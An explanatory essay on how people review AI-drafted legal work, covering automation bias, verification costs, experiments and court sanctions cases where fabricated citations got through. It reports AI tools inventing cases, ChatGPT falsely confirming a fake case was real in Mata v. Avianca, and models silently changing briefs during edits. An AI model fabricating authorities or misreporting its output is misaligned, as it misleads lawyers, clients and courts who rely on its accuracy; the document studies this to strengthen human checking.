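Fluent prose makes reviewers more likely to miss errors. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) compared legal advice from ChatGPT with advice from lawyers in three experiments with 288 participants. The researchers explain in Stuff that participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers' when they did not know its source, and equally willing when they did. One likely reason is that ChatGPT used more complex language. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) found that in most of 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems,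 the writer never mentioned checking the advice.

Those were lay people, who can't judge legal advice on its substance. Lawyers are warier. In a survey of in-house legal professionals by the staffing company Paragon Legal, only one in five placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, and two-thirds had corrected or overridden it, according to ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*. The survey can't show how many errors they failed to correct. Reviewers can also resist automation bias, since the law students in the default-judgment trial caught most of their assistant's mistakes when they had a checklist.

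### Verification drift

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, coined the term "verification drift" for a gradual loss of caution. A user starts out wary of the model's output but, after reading a lot of polished and mostly accurate text, comes to feel that checking is unnecessary.

*Borderline disaster* (2025) is Alimardani's study of a law assignment on autonomous vehicles. The students were allowed to use AI, practised verifying its output and received feedback on their attempts. Of the 72 enrolled, 28 agreed to let Alimardani study their work. Wholly invented sources were rare, but several students cited real sources for claims those sources did not contain.

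Alimardani gives two examples of students misstating a source in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas, but the source made that claim only for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another wrote that Caterpillar's driverless trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material in 2021–22, but the source did not give that period for the tonnage.

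These students missed errors after training. Alimardani offers fading caution as one possible explanation, but the study relied on finished assignments and could not confirm it. Some students may instead have run out of time or never intended to check. The study also had no untrained group for comparison.

It is still plausible that reviewers check less carefully as they go, because most checks find no error. If 3% of a brief's citations are faulty, a reviewer has a 54% chance of finding the first 20 all correct (0.97^20). After an hour or two without finding a fault, skimming the rest feels reasonable. But if the faults are independent, there is still a 46% chance that the next 20 citations contain at least one. A researcher could test for this drift directly by logging which citations reviewers open, and in what order.

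### Judging an analysis someone else wrote

A reviewer can read every cited source and still not know whether the analysis is right. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers often struggle to understand a model's answer to a complex or unfamiliar legal question well enough to evaluate it. They think junior lawyers have the most trouble. Limited understanding also makes it harder to advise a client or adapt the argument to new facts. In the abstract of their 2025 draft, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues write that the difficulty has "nothing to do with" hallucinated sources, so better citation software would not remove it.

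The explanation comes from an essay that does not quantify the effect, but lawyers' own accounts of reviewing make it believable. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports interviews with four lawyers about how they check a colleague's answer to a question about a contract. One compares each sentence with the relevant clause, which mainly takes patience. Another first identifies the key elements the answer must include, such as all five exceptions if there are five. This requires the reviewer to work out independently what a complete answer contains.

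University students can also struggle to judge AI output on subjects they don't know well. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. One student accepted a wrong answer on an unfamiliar point of tax law and concluded that judging such answers depends on knowing the field.

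The trial reported by Minnesota Law is more reassuring about students who use AI to prepare, but unlike those students, a partner who receives a finished memo has not worked through the sources. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a consultancy report which concludes that dependence on AI is impairing junior lawyers' judgment. That conclusion is based on the opinions of 16 law firm leaders who were interviewed, not on a test of anyone's judgment.

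### Time pressure and the verification-value paradox

Some reviewers know how to check a draft but lack the time. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in American public defense. They note that some public defenders in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours for each. One interviewee, a private attorney who takes public defense cases, could not afford Westlaw and relied on a free database. The interviewees wanted mandatory human verification of AI output, although most had never used AI professionally.

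Lawyers with more time still have to decide whether checking leaves any of the saving intact. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that it often does not, because gains in efficiency bring a matching need to verify by hand. In the commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis. The paper assesses net value by setting the efficiency gain against the cost of verification, in a passage quoted by Xira. Since reviewers also miss things, the sum needs a third term:

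V = S − C − L, where L = nπ(1 − R)K.

V is the net value in hours, S the drafting time saved, C the checking time and L the expected loss from missed errors. L depends on the number of citations n, the share π that are faulty, the reviewer's catch rate R and the time K lost to each missed fault.

Take a brief with 40 citations, of which 3% are faulty, so that it contains 1.2 faults on average. Suppose the model saves ten hours of drafting, a full check takes ten minutes per citation and catches 90% of faults, and each missed fault costs the equivalent of 20 hours' work. (All these figures are illustrative.)

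| How the lawyer checks | Time saved (S) | Checking time (C) | Expected loss (L) | Net value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 h | 0 h | 24 h | −14 h |
| Every citation, 10 minutes each | 10 h | 6.7 h | 2.4 h | +0.9 h |
| Every citation, with links that cut checking time by 44% | 10 h | 3.7 h | 2.4 h | +3.9 h |
| Every citation, plus six hours repeating the research | 10 h | 12.7 h | 2.4 h | −5.1 h |

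The second row is close to Yuvaraj's prediction, since checking and residual risk use up nearly all of the saving. In the last row, the lawyer repeats the research to look for controlling cases missing from the draft, so using the model takes more time than it saves. A lawyer who skips that search keeps the time saved but accepts a risk of omissions that the table does not include. The argument is therefore strong wherever checking requires redoing the work.

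It is much weaker where the software takes the reviewer straight to the evidence. The 44% in the third row comes from an experiment by Norkute and others that Nielsen and colleagues describe. Two legally trained employees reviewed one-sentence AI summaries of legal complaints. When the software shaded the words that had most influenced the summary, their average time fell from 148 seconds to 83. A simpler method, which highlighted any words the summary shared with the complaint, saved no time. The employees also said they trusted the summaries more with the shading, so they may have saved some of that time by reading less carefully.

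Other tests had similar results. In *JudgmentLens* (2026), a structured view of court judgments with links to the original text cut average reading time from 14.7 minutes to 10.4, although some links opened several passages and readers had to find the right one. *HoT* (2025) highlighted the facts behind a model's answers to general questions and cut checking time by nearly 25%. It also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

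Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique by a legal practitioner, objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data and discusses transactional lawyers in only one paragraph. It also points out that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos. If a firm would already spend five minutes checking each citation in a brief written without the model, only the other five minutes count against the model, and the net value in the second row rises from 0.9 hours to 4.3.

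A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice replied in the comments that an invented case can take a long time to rule out, because there is no real case for the search to find. A paid database makes the search much shorter, but not every lawyer can afford one.

Checking time depends on how many claims the draft makes and how hard each is to confirm. Nothing in the formula makes it rise in step with the drafting time saved, as the paradox requires. Newer models cite more cases, and more obscure ones, which increases checking time. Better links reduce it, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

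The same arithmetic suggests why a lawyer might rationally check too little. Spending ten minutes checking a citation is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger expected loss, so K, the loss from a bad citation, must exceed 10/(0.03 × 0.9) minutes, or about six hours. If the fault rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, the threshold rises to about 62 hours. Much of the harm from a bad citation falls on the client, the opponent and the court, so a lawyer who counts only their own loss will stop checking sooner than the others would like, and sooner still as the tools improve.

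### Experiments with warnings

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the model makes mistakes. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. According to Scientific American, the warned students were significantly more likely to verify the source summaries. The warning had no significant effect on the mathematics tasks, where few students checked the answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a real deadline.

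A warning can also lower trust without changing what people believe. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading AI-generated article. An advance warning reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect. Correcting the specific falsehoods reduced the article's influence, but only a correction combined with the warning eliminated it.

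*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. Its 400 online participants answered logic questions from the law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, half of it wrong, and answered again. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants followed good advice 66% of the time and resisted bad advice 44% of the time. A one-sentence reminder to verify raised these figures to 71% and 56%.

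Highlighting the words with the highest model uncertainty raised resistance to bad advice to 62%. Use of good advice fell to 52%, but this drop was not statistically significant. None of the interventions significantly improved the final scores, and none improved appropriate reliance on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

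Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising, and in one study they improved error detection in three domains. A law firm, for example, would tell reviewers that the tool often cites the wrong page or overstates what a real case decided.

### Explanations, sources and rewards

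Asking the model to justify its answers can backfire. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answers came with an explanation, three source links, or both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
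|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with a language model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Source links alone cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, but adding an explanation removed almost all of that benefit. This is worrying because legal research tools usually supply both. The overall rate of agreement with wrong answers means little, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

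Links help only readers who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. A quotation displayed beside the claim might help more readers because it needs no click, although this experiment did not test that. Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, agreeing with 69.7% of such answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. A model that gives more consistent explanations may therefore remove one of the few signs of error that readers notice unprompted.

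Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School study "cognitive surrender", their term for accepting an AI's answer with little or no reasoning of one's own. One of their experiments comes closest to testing the effect of accountability. Participants received feedback on each item and cash for correct answers. Shaw told Scientific American that both reduced deference to faulty AI, but neither eliminated it. Time pressure increased cognitive surrender, according to a vendor's column in Lawyers Weekly.

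Lawyers can face a severe penalty for a bad citation, but this happens rarely and months later, and nobody tells them after each citation whether they judged it correctly.

Fear of a penalty does not teach reviewers how to find errors. For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Most (81.6%) knew that submitting hallucinated cases could lead to contempt proceedings, yet 71.1% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI, and 52.6% only sometimes cross-checked its output. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had never seen one.

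John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences teach students to check. But students who check more will also find more fakes, so checking could equally explain the bad experiences. The survey used a convenience sample and relied on students' reports of their own habits, so it can't settle which explanation is right. If experience does teach caution, firms could provide that experience safely by planting known errors in training drafts and showing reviewers which ones they missed.

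### Whether expertise protects

None of the experiments on warnings, explanations or rewards used practising lawyers. The evidence from lawyers consists of interviews, a survey of in-house staff and a timing test with two employees, so any claim about expertise is partly guesswork.

Expertise should help most with omissions and weak analysis, because spotting them requires knowing what a good answer contains. It probably helps less with a plausible misstatement of a real source, because an expert who finds the sentence believable has no reason to open the source. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the planted errors despite their medical training.

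Alimardani, a lecturer, also missed several plausible errors at first when marking students' work, despite knowing the subject and having taught the students how to verify AI output. Alimardani found the errors only when the study required comparing every claim with its source, which took several hours per assignment.

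## How fabricated citations passed several layers of review

Alimardani marked those assignments alone, but several people handle most court papers before a judge relies on them. When a fabricated citation gets through anyway, the judge usually issues an order to show cause, requiring the lawyers to explain why the court should not punish them. Their answers and the judge's findings are the best record of who was supposed to check a filing and what each person did. The lawyers' accounts may be self-serving, and judges sometimes disbelieve them.

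Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it supports the filing's legal claims. This applies to every signer, so two lawyers should have checked a brief that carries two signatures.

### The drafter

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief for a passenger suing an airline. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had supplied was real, and it answered yes. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers tried to look them up and told the judge they could not find them. When the judge asked for copies, Schwartz and LoDuca filed text that ChatGPT had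 also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

ChatGPT had been public for about three months when they filed that brief, and many lawyers did not yet know that it invented cases. The lawyers in the later cases had far more warning, and several of them worked with colleagues or under rules that should have stopped the error.

### An edit after the research was done

A lawyer can research a brief properly and still file false citations if a model rewrites the text afterwards. In *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor*, an appeal to the Connecticut Supreme Court, a lawyer researched the brief in Lexis, then used ChatGPT to reorganise it and shorten it to fit the word limit. The lawyer later filed a list of corrections, and in February 2026 the court ordered answers about the use of AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *The AI "Writing Help" Trap* quotes the reply, in which the lawyer said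 they had not noticed before filing that the AI had "intuitively made changes to the brief". They had since found the errors by comparing the quotations with their sources by hand.

That is the lawyer's own account, but it is plausible. In the Midwest Frontier AI post, someone who trains lawyers describes using a model to turn course notes into slides. One note recorded that opposing counsel had identified a fake citation, and another that the judge had called it "a mutant citation". The model merged the two and wrote that opposing counsel had identified "mutant citations". The trainer knew the material well and still thought the mistake would have been easy to miss.

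An expert witness in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a 2025 federal case in Minnesota, left placeholders in a draft as reminders to add references. When ChatGPT edited the text, it probably treated the placeholders as instructions to write references. The expert pasted the edited text, which cited academic articles that do not exist, back into the document. Opposing counsel found the fabricated citations and asked the court to exclude the testimony.

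A cite-check covers only the version that the checker read, so it has to come after the model's last edit, or someone has to repeat it. Contract lawyers already have a quicker option, a redline between the checked version and the final one, which shows every altered word. Midwest Frontier AI also suggests asking the model for a list of proposed changes instead of a rewritten document. A redline is safer, because the model may leave something out of its list.

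### The firm's written policy

Some firms have a written rule that lawyers must verify AI output. In June 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued a sanctions order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* that shows how easily a lawyer can ignore such a rule. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city in a dispute over legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from outside Mississippi and a local lawyer. In late 2025, the city's filings cited four cases that do not exist, and Withers's cited two.

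| Lawyer | Role | What the lawyer did | Firm's AI policy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kathryn Williams | Lead, for the city | Researched with AI and did not verify the results | Required independent verification | $3,500 fine; two-year ban from the court |
| Mark McClinton | Local, for the city | Let Williams add his signature to papers he had not read | None | $1,000 fine; removed from the case |
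| Kathleen Wilson | Lead, for Withers | Drafted with AI and did not verify the citations | None | $2,500 fine; two-year ban; course on AI ethics |
| Shauncey Ridgeway | Local, for Withers | Discussed drafts but did not check citations | Had a policy | $1,000 fine; removed from the case |

Williams is a partner at a Texas firm that had begun using a legal research program about three months before Judge Sharion Aycock raised the problem. The firm's policy required lawyers to verify the program's output, and most of the training courses Williams took in 2025 touched on AI. She first told the court that the program covered the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern that Williams had used it for a Mississippi case anyway, Williams said it covered the region.

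Aycock found that Williams had deliberately disregarded her firm's safeguard, and that this was bad faith. The policy relied on the person writing the brief to enforce it on herself, and a partner may have no superior who checks that she did. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case that Aycock cites, a lawyer also filed citations he had not verified, although his firm had internal controls meant to keep fabricated ones out of court.

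Wilson worked alone, had no policy, and told the court that she had not known what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her. These two filings don't show that policies are useless, since a policy may have stopped other errors that never reached a court. But a firm that wants its policy to work could require whoever checks the citations to keep a record, such as a copy of each cited opinion, for another person to look at before filing.

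Williams also pointed out that her filings had stated the law correctly, even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted the Alabama judge, who had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck". That judge had also worried that a lighter penalty would tempt lawyers who were already confident of their conclusion.

The clients suffered too, because Aycock cancelled a trial set for March 2026 and both sides had to look for new lawyers. Penalties can be harsher than these. According to the law firm Steptoe, a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers five days before the Mississippi order in *LNU v. Blanche*, another case involving hallucinated citations.

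### Co-counsel and local counsel

American courts often let an out-of-state lawyer appear in a single case if a locally licensed lawyer joins. In northern Mississippi, the court's rules make the local lawyer responsible for how the proceeding is conducted. McClinton treated that role as a formality. He had let Williams put his electronic signature on earlier papers he had not read. He did not know she was filing these two, and he did not open them when the court's system automatically notified him.

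Ridgeway did more, discussing the substance of the drafts Wilson sent her, but she did not look at the citations. After the judge's order, she arranged an analysis of every citation in Withers's filings since the case arrived in Mississippi. It turned up several more misstatements of law, a fake quotation and a second appearance of one of the invented cases, so the errors were not hard to find once somebody checked. Neither local lawyer used AI personally or knew that the lead lawyer was using it, which may have made them less suspicious of a tidy draft.

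More signatures do not necessarily help. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. The judge released one of them from further sanctions and set the others' sanctions according to their roles. If each of the five had independently had even a 50% chance of noticing a given fake, all five would have missed it only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). Signatures provide that protection only if each signer opens the cited case.

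A well-regarded research tool may also make people less careful. In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot.com*, a lead lawyer and a local lawyer submitted a motion with errors that, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026), came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty citations. Some authorities did not support the point, some came from the wrong jurisdiction, and some quotations were inaccurate. The judge fined one lawyer $4,000 and ordered both to send the ruling to interested parties.

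Judges disagree about how much to blame the local lawyer. In a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the lead lawyer filed a brief with more than 20 fake citations and quotations. The court dismissed the case and imposed a $15,500 penalty. According to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026), the judge then ordered the local lawyer to pay 15% of the costs and fees, about $14,200, because his failure to participate meaningfully had allowed the fake citations to be filed.

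A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more forgiving in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct over a 2025 brief with AI-generated authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

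His explanation suggests that the schedule was at fault as well as the people. A lawyer who receives a long brief an hour before the deadline can sign it, refuse or ask for more time, but can't review it properly. Sparing such a lawyer punishment seems fair if the lead lawyer caused the delay. But it also gives other local lawyers less reason to insist on getting a draft early enough to check.

### Supervisors at large firms

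At a large firm, a supervisor should review a junior lawyer's work before it reaches a court. This safeguard failed at Pinsent Masons, an international firm, in an English insolvency case in 2026. The case began with a block transfer application, which moves a group of insolvency matters from one office-holder to another. A junior associate used AI to research a point of law and gave the court a false version of part of an insolvency rule, Rule 12.37(5).

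The application had almost no outside readers. Courts nearly always decide such applications without a hearing, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026). The judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) records that the respondent neither appeared nor had a lawyer at the hearing. The law firm Conyers explains that the error came to light because the judge could not see what power the court had to grant part of the application, and asked.

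The associate then used AI to draft two letters in reply, and both misled the court. The Law Gazette reports that the judge concluded the associate had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" and that a solicitor and a partner had failed to supervise properly. The judge intended the ruling as a public admonishment. Pinsent Masons apologised and referred itself to the solicitors' regulator.

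According to SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* (2026), the judge indicated that a clear explanation and a suitable apology might have been enough to treat the matter as a regrettable error, with no further action except making the firm bear the costs. The supervisors therefore had a second chance, and had every reason to read the rule themselves. The government publishes it free online, so checking it would have taken minutes.

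LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) describes the fabricated material as case citations, but the other accounts agree that it was the text of a rule. Rule 12.37 exists, so a reviewer who checked only that each reference was real would have missed the fabrication. LawFuel also mentions that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, had recently apologised to a judge over fabricated citations.

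### The correction

After someone points out an error, the lawyers get another chance to read the sources, knowing that something is wrong. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the lawyers used that chance badly. An order to show cause sets out the sequence of events (Will, 2026).

The plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, 2026. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the text with a generative AI tool and not verifying the citations, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief. The corrected version removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements.

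For example, the brief cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people who must act in someone else's interest) almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but still cited the case for the principle, a misrepresentation that is harder to find than the original misquotation.

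The defendants wrote again to list the remaining errors. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the other side should have talked to him before telling the judge. The judge, Lori Will, answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations. She also cited *Mata*, where the court found bad faith because the lawyers kept defending fake cases after their opponent had exposed them.

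*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired the AI subcommittee of his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. He was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities or rechecking the citations after their review.

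In *Leiske*, unlike the other cases here, someone apparently checked the citations before filing. The check may have failed because the junior attorney and the paralegal missed the errors, or because they found some that nobody fixed. In the order, Will asked what instructions they had, which databases they used, and whether the paralegal's edits had reached the final brief. Any firm could ask itself the same questions before filing.

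Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reported that the firm and Rollo apologised and asked the court not to impose sanctions. In November 2026 Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. She did not sanction the firm because its policy, in force since July 2025, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and because more than 200 employees had completed training on AI ethics before the filing. She saw no point in sending Rollo on a course, since he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own.

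Other lawyers have corrected the citations without accurately explaining how the errors arose. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department prosecutor who filed a pleading with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. When the court demanded an answer, he blamed the errors on a draft filed by mistake and did not mention that they came from an AI tool. The department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his duty of candour.

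A promise to do better is also weak protection. Wilson apologised to Aycock in January 2026 but in March filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court citing nonexistent cases and statutes. In Ohio, two lawyers promised a judge that all citations in their future filings would be accurate. Within days they submitted a mediation statement that brought them back before the same judge (US District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, 2026). This appears to be the case reported in Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026), where the judge held two lawyers in contempt and imposed $7,500 in sanctions.

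Courts can be more lenient when a lawyer is promptly honest about an error. In another Delaware federal case, Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed erroneous arguments drafted by generative AI without properly reviewing them. She relied on his account of what had happened and his understanding of how serious it was, and contrasted him with an earlier lawyer who knew that nobody could find the full text of a fake case "but kept silent". She also warned that further AI mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions.

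### The judge

If the lawyers on both sides miss a false citation, the judge and the judge's staff are the last people who can stop it before it affects a ruling. Trial judges in the United States often ask the winning side to write a proposed order, which the judge can edit and sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, apparently written by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that do not exist.

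The wife pointed this out on appeal. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated (cancelled) the order and sent the case back. It also fined the husband's lawyer $2,500 after finding that most of the citations in his appeal brief were bogus too. A proposed order is awkward to review because the judge has already decided who wins and may read it mainly to check that the result is right.

Two federal judges withdrew their own flawed rulings in the summer of 2025. Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge mentioned earlier, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit in an opinion that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and quoted words that do not appear in them. The defendants' lawyers wrote to him about the errors. According to Bloomberg Law, Neals said that the law school of the intern he blamed strictly prohibits interns from using AI. So a ban on AI, like a rule about verifying its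 output, can fail without anyone noticing until an opponent reads the result.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The first version named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law, and the state's lawyers asked him to clarify the order. Wingate later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the first version.

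Both judges explained that the draft had gone onto the public docket before their usual review, which makes these failures different from *Shahid*. The reviewers in chambers may be good at finding false citations, but nothing stopped a document from going out before they saw it. To address this, Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft and a printed copy of every cited case to accompany it.

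A false citation can also do more harm in a ruling than in a brief, because the ruling can itself be cited. A later cite-checker who looks it up will find a real decision that states the false proposition. A New York bill introduced in November 2026 would make it judicial misconduct to knowingly or recklessly use material fabricated authority in a ruling. Brinsa notes that the bill also covers materially false descriptions of real decisions, the kind of error that remained after the correction in *Leiske*.

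### Who found the errors

Opposing lawyers were often the first to notice the errors. They raised them in *Mata*, *Kohls* and *Leiske*, and the losing side's lawyers raised them in all three of the flawed judicial rulings. In *Moulder v. Davis School District* (US District Court for the District of Utah, 2026), the defendants' lawyers found two non-existent cases and a non-existent quotation in the plaintiffs' papers. Judges found the errors in *Withers*, the Pennsylvania case, the November 2026 Delaware case and *Cork v Smith*.

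An opponent has good reason to be thorough, having not written the draft, having no need to spare a colleague's feelings, and gaining from every error. The reviewers on the drafter's own side mostly trusted someone else to have checked. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, McClinton on Williams, and Rollo on a junior attorney and a paralegal. The Georgia judge seems to have relied on the lawyer who had won.

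Opposing lawyers also miss many false citations. In *Withers*, the plaintiff's lawyers responded to a motion whose supporting brief cited an invented case, and neither side had raised any of the six fakes before the judge did. In the Pennsylvania case, the judge spotted the problem first and began drafting an order to show cause, but waited to see whether the other side would also use false citations. The other side did not, and it flagged only one false quotation, while the judge had found eight bad citations. The opponents may have noticed more problems and mentioned only the one that helped them most.

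Some documents have no opponent. Nobody opposed the application in *Cork v Smith*, and most of the debt claims that the Los Angeles court reviews go unanswered.

None of this shows how often review succeeds, because a fabricated citation that a cite-checker removes never leads to a court order. A hundred public failures could come from 10,000 drafts with fake citations if reviewers fixed 99% of them, or from 200 such drafts if reviewers fixed half.

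The public cases probably also distort the picture of which errors get through. A judge or opponent can prove in minutes that a case does not exist, and the lawyer who cited it has little to say in reply. When a brief misdescribes a real case, the opponent may simply argue that the lawyer read it too generously, a routine objection, and the judge may rule on the point without asking whether a model wrote the description. Such errors may therefore be more common in filed papers than the sanctions orders suggest.

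## Professional duties, sanctions and whether they deter

The lawyers in those cases mostly broke rules that are older than language models. A lawyer who signs a federal filing without looking up the cases has broken Rule 11, no matter who or what invented them. Other duties come with the licence to practise. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that states adopt with their own changes. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, pick out four that bear on AI drafts:

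- competence, which includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology;
- diligence, which they read as requiring an independent check of every citation, quotation and holding;
- candour, which forbids knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court;
- supervision, which makes senior lawyers responsible for seeing that juniors and assistants meet the same standards.

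A lawyer who unknowingly cites a fake case in a filing has breached the duty of competence or diligence. A lawyer who defends the case after a judge has questioned it also breaches the duty of candour, which is how Restrepo and colleagues read *Mata*. Courts do not always impose sanctions. In *United States v. Cohen*, the court declined to do so because the evidence did not establish bad faith.

Rule 11 and its state equivalents apply only to court papers, so a lawyer who drafts a contract with an unenforceable clause does not violate them. The client can sue for malpractice, but must first discover the fault and then prove that it caused a loss. The public record of sanctions therefore provides very little evidence about contracts.

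### Rules written with AI in mind

Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024 and quoted by Williams, the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", and may draw on other people's knowledge of the tool. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now wants it to draft arguments from long ones. The earlier experience may not apply, because the task is different.

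Courts have written simpler rules. The New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Part 161, 2026) took effect on June 1. It permits AI in court papers and says filers should not have to disclose it, since their duties are the same whether or not they use it. The duty to check appears in a model rule that each court can choose to adopt. Where a court adopts it, anyone who used AI must "carefully review" the paper and make sure it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. The signature then certifies that the paper was reviewed and contains no invented material.

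Since June 15, 2026, a mandatory statewide rule in Florida has provided that everyone who signs a court filing, lawyer or not, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) wrote this requirement to replace differing local orders, and barred courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. An older clause of the same rule, about having good grounds for the document, applies only to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief. The new clause has no such qualifier, so on its face a lawyer violates it by citing a fake case even in good faith.

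Some courts still want filers to disclose AI use. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI, according to Restrepo and colleagues. Disclosure helps a supervisor or judge identify which papers to read with suspicion, but it does nothing to make the filer check them.

The New York and Florida rules are clearest about fabricated citations. New York's certification covers "fabricated or fictitious" material, which arguably excludes a real case that the brief misdescribes. Florida lawyers will probably dispute whether such a case is "accurately cited". Neither certification mentions omitted controlling cases, although older duties still apply to both misdescription and omission.

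England's leading ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which two judges dealt with fictitious citations from two lawsuits. At an earlier hearing in the Haringey case, another judge could not determine whether AI had produced five fictitious cases. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that he still referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs. He was especially scathing about the solicitors' description of the fakes as "cosmetic errors".

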